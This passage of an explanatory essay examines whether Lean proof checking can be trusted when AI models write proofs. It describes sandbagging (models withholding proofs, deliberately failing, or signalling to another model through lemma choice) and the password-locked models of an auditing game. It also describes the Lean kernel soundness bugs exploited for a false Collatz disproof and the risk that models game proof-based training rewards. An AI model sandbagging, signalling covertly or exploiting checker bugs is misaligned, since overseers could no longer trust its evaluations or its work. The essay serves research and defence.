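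An auditor could learn much more from this tree than from the finished script. Before the agent chooses, the compiler lists every lemma whose form fits the goal, without ranking them, so the record could include the options the agent passed over. If the agent takes the third of four lemmas, it may have expected a shorter proof, or it may have been using the choice to send two bits to another model. The record would be the same either way. The reasons an agent gives in its notes are no more reliable than any other chain of thought, and ShannonProver treats notes returned with an unfinished proof as hints.

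The tree would make it easier to test for motives, though. An auditor could start many fresh agents from the same saved state and tell only some of them that a particular reader will see the proof, or that a particular result will earn a reward. If the agents' choices of lemma changed with this information, the mathematics could not explain the difference. Ma and colleagues did not run this test.

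The researchers had to decide when an agent was really stuck. In their controlled comparisons, when an agent announced it was giving up, they prompted it to try another strategy, and they stopped the run after three such announcements in a row without progress. This is a sensible way to limit costs, but it relies on the agent's own report that it can do no more.

### What a missing proof means

A valid proof is strong evidence that a model is able to prove the result. With Aria's help, Claude Opus 4.7 proved the 4,257 Iris lemmas. It may have remembered some of the human proofs, which were public, but Aria's proofs differed from them except in trivial cases. Aria also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean.

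A missing proof is much weaker evidence of inability. Let c be the share of a set of theorems that a model could prove, and w the share of those proofs that it deliberately withholds. The share s that it actually proves is then:

```
s = c × (1 − w)

                     c      w      s
honest model        60%     0     60%
sandbagging model   90%    1/3    60%
```

Given 100 theorems, the honest model tries them all and fails on 40. The sandbagging model fails on 10 and withholds 30 proofs it could have written. The kernel accepts 60 proofs from each. A score of 60 percent therefore shows that a model can prove at least 60 percent of the theorems, but not how many more it could prove.

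Failed attempts do not settle the matter either. This one tries to prove the swap theorem:

```lean
theorem swap_failed (a b : Prop) (h : a ∧ b) : b ∧ a :=
  And.exchange_halves h
```

Lean rejects it because there is no lemma called `And.exchange_halves`. According to *MathAdv* (2026), provers commonly fail by inventing lemmas with plausible names, skipping a necessary case, or repeating steps without making progress. A model that knew the proof could submit this file on purpose, and Lean would return the same error.

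Lean can check a proof that a statement is false, but it cannot check a model's claim that it cannot prove a true one. The same uncertainty applies to the logic problems that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 reported they could not settle. Testers can rule out one innocent explanation for a failure, that the theorem was false, by using theorems with known proofs, as Kan and colleagues did with Iris.

### An auditing game

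Sandbagging is hard to detect even when researchers know that some models may be doing it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, though some had odd behaviors meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team without the password had to work out which models were sandbagging.

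After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging and missed one of the two sandbaggers. In a second phase, with another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5.

The sandbagger that the team missed at first, code-named Cedar, had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, and the team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. The honest models looked more suspicious. An AI investigator accused one of them partly because its score of 49.9 percent was so close to half. Another, a copy of a small Llama model padded to look larger, drew suspicion because it repeated commands that had already failed, which ordinary Lean provers also do when they are stuck.

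Examining the models' internal activity worked somewhat better. The blue team used probes, simple classifiers that look for patterns associated with deception, which correctly gave Cedar high scores. But the probes also gave high scores to some models that the red team had trained to overuse double negatives, and the blue team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

The blue team's most helpful method was to train each suspect, for each test, on one correct solution by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. This exposed Cedar. The team ran out of time to try the method on the one test where the other sandbagger was underperforming, but later analysis found that it would have raised that model's score by about 35 percentage points. The training also raised one honest model's score on a science test by 10 points, which kept the team suspicious of it. Further training is therefore better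 at recovering hidden ability than at showing that a model was hiding it.

The red team had directly trained its models to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that plans its sandbagging in a chain of thought may be easier to catch. But it might also adapt to resist training meant to restore its performance, while models locked with a password may be unusually easy to unlock.

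### Remedies from outside the proof language

Later experiments have found more specific signs of withheld effort, mostly in small models. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, when told to underperform on multiple-choice questions, put 58 percent of its answers in positions E and F. An auditor of Lean proofs could look for a similarly odd mix of errors. In both cases, a more capable model could avoid detection by imitating the spread of honest mistakes.

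In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) studied the internal activity of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that they had prompted or trained to sandbag. They found that early layers encoded the decision to underperform and a later layer put it into effect. Resetting that signal at a single layer in between restored the models' full ability. It is unclear whether this would work on a much larger model that sandbagged without being trained to. Detectors that read internal activity and work on one kind of deception have often failed on another, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

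*Propensities Please* (2026) proposes testing for the motive instead. The researchers give a model ordinary data-analysis questions but present them as a test of whether it could falsify research. They then train it on documents that make this claim more believable and see whether its score drops. A drop could show that the model was willing to sandbag, but it would not show that the model had done so on any other test. A search in late 2026 found no published figures for how often the newest frontier models sandbag without being told to.

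This design would also suit theorem proving. A tester could present the same theorems twice, once as routine exercises and once as a test that might lead to restrictions on the model. Lean would grade both sets of proofs without error or bias, and would guarantee that any proof used for further training was correct. But the evidence of sandbagging would come from how the model's performance changed with the description or with training, and the method would work equally well with any other test that has reliable answers.

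Comparing models can also help detect withheld effort. In a smaller trial of Aria, the open model Kimi K2.6 proved the same 40 Iris lemmas as Claude Opus 4.7, but elsewhere it often failed on proofs longer than about fifty lines. If Opus had failed on many short lemmas that Kimi could prove, a tester would have had good reason to look closer. But comparison with a trusted model misled the blue team, because honest models responded so differently to the same prompts. And when the strongest available model fails to prove a theorem, there may be no other model whose success would show that it could have done better.

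## A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture and the reliability of the checker

All the cases so far rest on the assumption that Lean rejects invalid proofs, but in July 2026 it accepted one about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, which is nearly a century old, says that repeating a simple procedure on any positive whole number eventually gives 1. The procedure is to halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

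On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old copy of nanoda, a separate Lean proof checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

### Three days from publication to fix

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained what had happened in a postmortem, which skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes at length. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof in Lean, and reported a soundness bug, meaning one that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. A proof of `False` is enough to prove anything else:

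```lean
theorem anything (P : Prop) (bad : False) : P :=
  False.elim bad
```

This theorem is valid. Anyone who could supply `bad` could use it to disprove the Collatz conjecture, and could prove the conjecture just as easily.

The developers had a fix within an hour of the report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

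The flaw was in how the kernel handles certain complicated type definitions. It rewrites them into a simpler form and checks that form, but the rewriting could drop part of the original without checking it. Kumar's file had a malformed expression in that part. Lean would have caught the expression in ordinary source code before it reached the kernel, so the file used a metaprogram, code that runs during compilation, to send the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura describes the flaw as a mistake in the software, not in the logic it implements.

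### A demonstration, not a deceptive model

The release notes from Lean (2026) credit Kumar with discovering the bug. In a comment under *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max, one of the two bettors, says that Kumar used it "cheekily" in launching a company. The company's product uses Candle, a formally verified proof checker that Kumar co-wrote. Max also says that anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could find the cheat.

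The incident was therefore a publicity stunt by a person and is not evidence that a model tried to deceive its user. How much the model contributed is less clear. The proof got past nanoda by using a second, unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and was no longer in nanoda's current version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggests that both bugs were found in the same month because models had just become good enough to find them.

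Breitner's idea has some support. By July 22, according to Lean (2026), the developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What each layer can stop

Hulin's bug and Kumar's differed in how many of Lean's safeguards they could defeat. The first safeguard is the kernel, but a hostile metaprogram running in the same process can interfere with it.

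The tool `comparator`, which checks a proof against a trusted statement, removes this opportunity. It compiles the untrusted file in a sandbox and exports the statements and proofs to a data file that cannot run code. It then runs the kernel on that data file, outside the sandbox. Hulin's bug could be exploited only by a program running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect people who used `comparator`.

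Kumar's did affect them. The malformed expression was part of a definition, and it survived the export. `comparator` could confirm that the statement was the right one and that the proof used no forbidden axioms, but it then relied on a kernel with the bug. The list of axioms would not have helped either, because the false proof used none.

Independent checkers, which examine the same exported file, are the remaining safeguard. Nanoda checked the part of the definition that the kernel missed. Kumar's proof passed only because the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted the malformed expression, which an up-to-date copy would have rejected. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied the kernel's method for handling these definitions.

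### Why two verdicts are better than one

Suppose that checkers A and B both examine an invalid proof. The chance that both accept it is:

```
P(A and B accept) = P(A accepts) × P(B accepts, given that A accepts)
```

If checkers A and B would each accept one invalid proof in a thousand and their bugs are unrelated, both will accept about one in a million. Those rates are invented, and the real odds can be much worse. If B copied the faulty code from A, as with lean4lean, B will almost always accept an invalid proof that A accepts. B is also more likely to accept it when somebody searches for a proof that both checkers will accept, as they did the Collatz proof.

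De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since fooling both kernels took two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both. According to a June presentation from Lean (2026), disagreements between checkers also expose bugs that neither checker would catch alone. Developers can look for disagreements on any proof, without knowing in advance whether it is valid.

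The next bugs showed that even separately written checkers can share a mistake. In August and September, the developers fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of `False`, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models. The table lists these three, based on the notes in Lean (2026) and Lean (2026), along with the two July bugs.

| Where the flaw was | Who found it | What other checks would have done |
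|---|---|---|
| Protection from programs running beside the kernel | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | `comparator` was enough to stop it |
| Handling of complicated type definitions | Kumar | nanoda did not have this bug, but lean4lean did |
| Stored answers that depended on the order of earlier questions | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | nanoda caught both known exploits |
| The test for whether an expression is a proposition | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | nanoda accepted the false proof too; the developers believe lean4lean would not |
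| A counter in the software that runs Lean programs | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Checkers that do not use that software were safe |

No single checker did best on every bug. Nanoda would have helped with the second, third and fifth. For the fourth, nanoda and the official kernel both accepted a false proof, which lean4lean would probably have rejected.

### Software underneath the kernel

The kernel is short enough for an expert to read, but it depends on software that is not. The last bug in the table was in Lean's runtime, which manages memory for Lean programs. The kernel also uses an outside library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Until August, some of Lean's official Linux releases included an old version of that library with bugs that could, in rare cases, make Lean produce wrong results.

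In *Who Watches the Watchers*, Gopinathan describes using a Claude agent to test lean-zip in April, before the false Collatz disproof. Lean-zip is a compression program with a Lean proof that unpacking a compressed file returns the original. Over a weekend, the agent ran more than 105 million tests and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof did not cover.

The security company Trail of Bits found another problem outside the kernel while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying its blue ticks beside a nonsensical proof short enough to fit in a screenshot. The cause was a flaw in a basic function for cutting up text, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

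In March, a researcher working with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven soundness bugs in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, and none in Lean's official kernel. By mid-September, newer models had helped people find several soundness bugs in Lean. The March result was evidence that Lean was harder than Rocq for that researcher and model to break, but weak evidence that Lean's kernel had no bugs.

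De Moura commented on the Collatz bug that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are so good at exploiting kernels, according to Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*. In the slides for *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, he calls the kernel's soundness essential for AI safety and warns that agents trained by reinforcement learning "will exploit every shortcut."

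### Can a proof assistant withstand an adversary?

Von Hippel and Dougherty had raised the general problem before the Collatz incident, in *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*. Proof assistants developed in a community of people who wanted their proofs to be right. A programmer who receives a file from a colleague can assume good faith and read the risky parts closely. Von Hippel and Dougherty think developers should instead assume the colleague is an AI that tends to cheat for rewards.

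They give several examples of what such a colleague could do. ACL2, an older proof assistant, has a command that tells it to trust the user's code, and they used this command to make it accept that 1 + 1 = 3. Lean's metaprograms could provide similar back doors. The public list of problems with the proof assistant Agda included 83 reports of proofs of `False`, nine of them still open. Even a standard axiom such as the axiom of choice can mislead, because it lets a model prove that an answer exists without giving any way to compute it. Such a proof is useless to someone who wanted a working program.

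A commenter replied that Lean's weaknesses reflected the developers' priorities, not any fundamental difficulty, and that fixing proof assistants was a promising way to get something an adversary could not cheat. The commenter knew of no holes in the kernel, and sensibly suggested writing the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them would be accidental, not chosen by a model to make its task easier. Another comment pointed to `comparator`.

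The two sides are closer than the post's title suggests. Von Hippel and Dougherty work on AI-written proofs and see "hardened proof cores" as part of the solution. The summer's bugs showed they were right that the kernel needed hardening, and the speed of the repairs supports the commenter's view that hardening it is possible. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, notes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems, and that another could turn up any day.

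The wager on AI-written proofs presents conflicting views on whether experts would notice an exploit. Max expects them to miss one because companies will train models on Lean and such training regularly produces cheating. This cheating may already have happened. Max does not know whether OpenAI searched for the bugs it reported or discovered some of them when a model in training used them to cheat.

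Thomas, who reviews Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but is betting that experts will catch a false proof within 48 hours. A suspicious proof ends up as an inert export file, which they can load into a fresh copy of Lean and examine in many ways. An exploit that gets past the kernel is unlikely to look normal in every one of these examinations. For instance, if someone writes out the malformed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Thomas worries more about a small exploit inside a huge proof. Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November, was 17 million lines long.

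This argument is good when the theorem is famous, because a claimed disproof would attract experts within hours. It offers little protection to a company that checks a million proofs a day during training, since nobody will examine any particular one.

### More checkers and harder tests

After the Collatz bug, the organization that develops Lean promised to invest in more checkers and more testing. The September release added several precautions to the kernel. It now checks some of the rules it generates from type definitions, which it previously accepted without checking, and it no longer computes with enormous numbers. Breitner has built a tool, lean-inductive-models, that translates complicated type definitions into simpler ones for checking. It also catches both known exploits of the third bug in the table. The developers of lean4lean are trying to prove in Lean that their checker is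 correct. Type definitions of the kind that caused the Collatz bug are among the last parts left to cover.

In January, Breitner had also announced a public competition for checkers (Breitner, 2026, *Lean Kernel Arena*). By late November, Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 entries, including one written in COBOL and one in TeX, a typesetting system. The competition tests each one on 97 invalid proofs. Fifteen entries, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, rejected all the invalid proofs, while nine accepted at least one. The others accepted none but failed to give a verdict on some.

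Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* now checks for the Collatz bug. An old version of the official kernel accepts the false proof, and the current one rejects it. A perfect score in the arena therefore shows only that a checker resists known tricks. Some entries are also versions of the same program, so there are fewer independent checkers than entries.

Security teams have started to treat such bugs like other software flaws. The Collatz bug is listed in the standard public catalogue of known vulnerabilities (Rapid7's *CVE-2026-72844*), so companies that scan their software for these can find out that their copy of Lean needs an update.

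### Compared with wrong statements and false axioms

A kernel bug is worse than a wrong theorem statement in one respect, because a model can use it to prove anything. A model that weakens a theorem's statement gets credit for that theorem only and has to find a new distortion for the next one, whereas it could reuse a working exploit for every theorem until somebody noticed.

But kernel bugs are much easier to repair than proofs of the wrong statement. Once the developers fix a bug, anyone can rerun old proofs in the new version and see which fail, without understanding the mathematics. Updating Lean won't reveal that a file proves a corollary instead of the main theorem.

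Wrong statements and false axioms also seem to be far more common, judging by OpenAI's October release and the first attempt to verify the cryptographic library. The kernel bugs, as far as anyone has reported, were found by people who were testing Lean or wanted to make a point. For someone checking one important proof with `comparator` and two or three up-to-date kernels, a mistake in the statement is a bigger risk than a kernel bug.

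Kernel bugs could do the most damage during training. If a company rewards a model whenever Lean accepts a proof, a model that stumbles on an exploit will get rewards for using it, and its rising score will look like progress in mathematics. The company could guard against this by including known false statements in the training problems, since an accepted proof of any of them would reveal a bug or an inconsistent axiom. It could also use a second, independent checker only for audits. Training would then not reward the model for learning to fool that checker, although an exploit of a bug that both checkers share would still get through.
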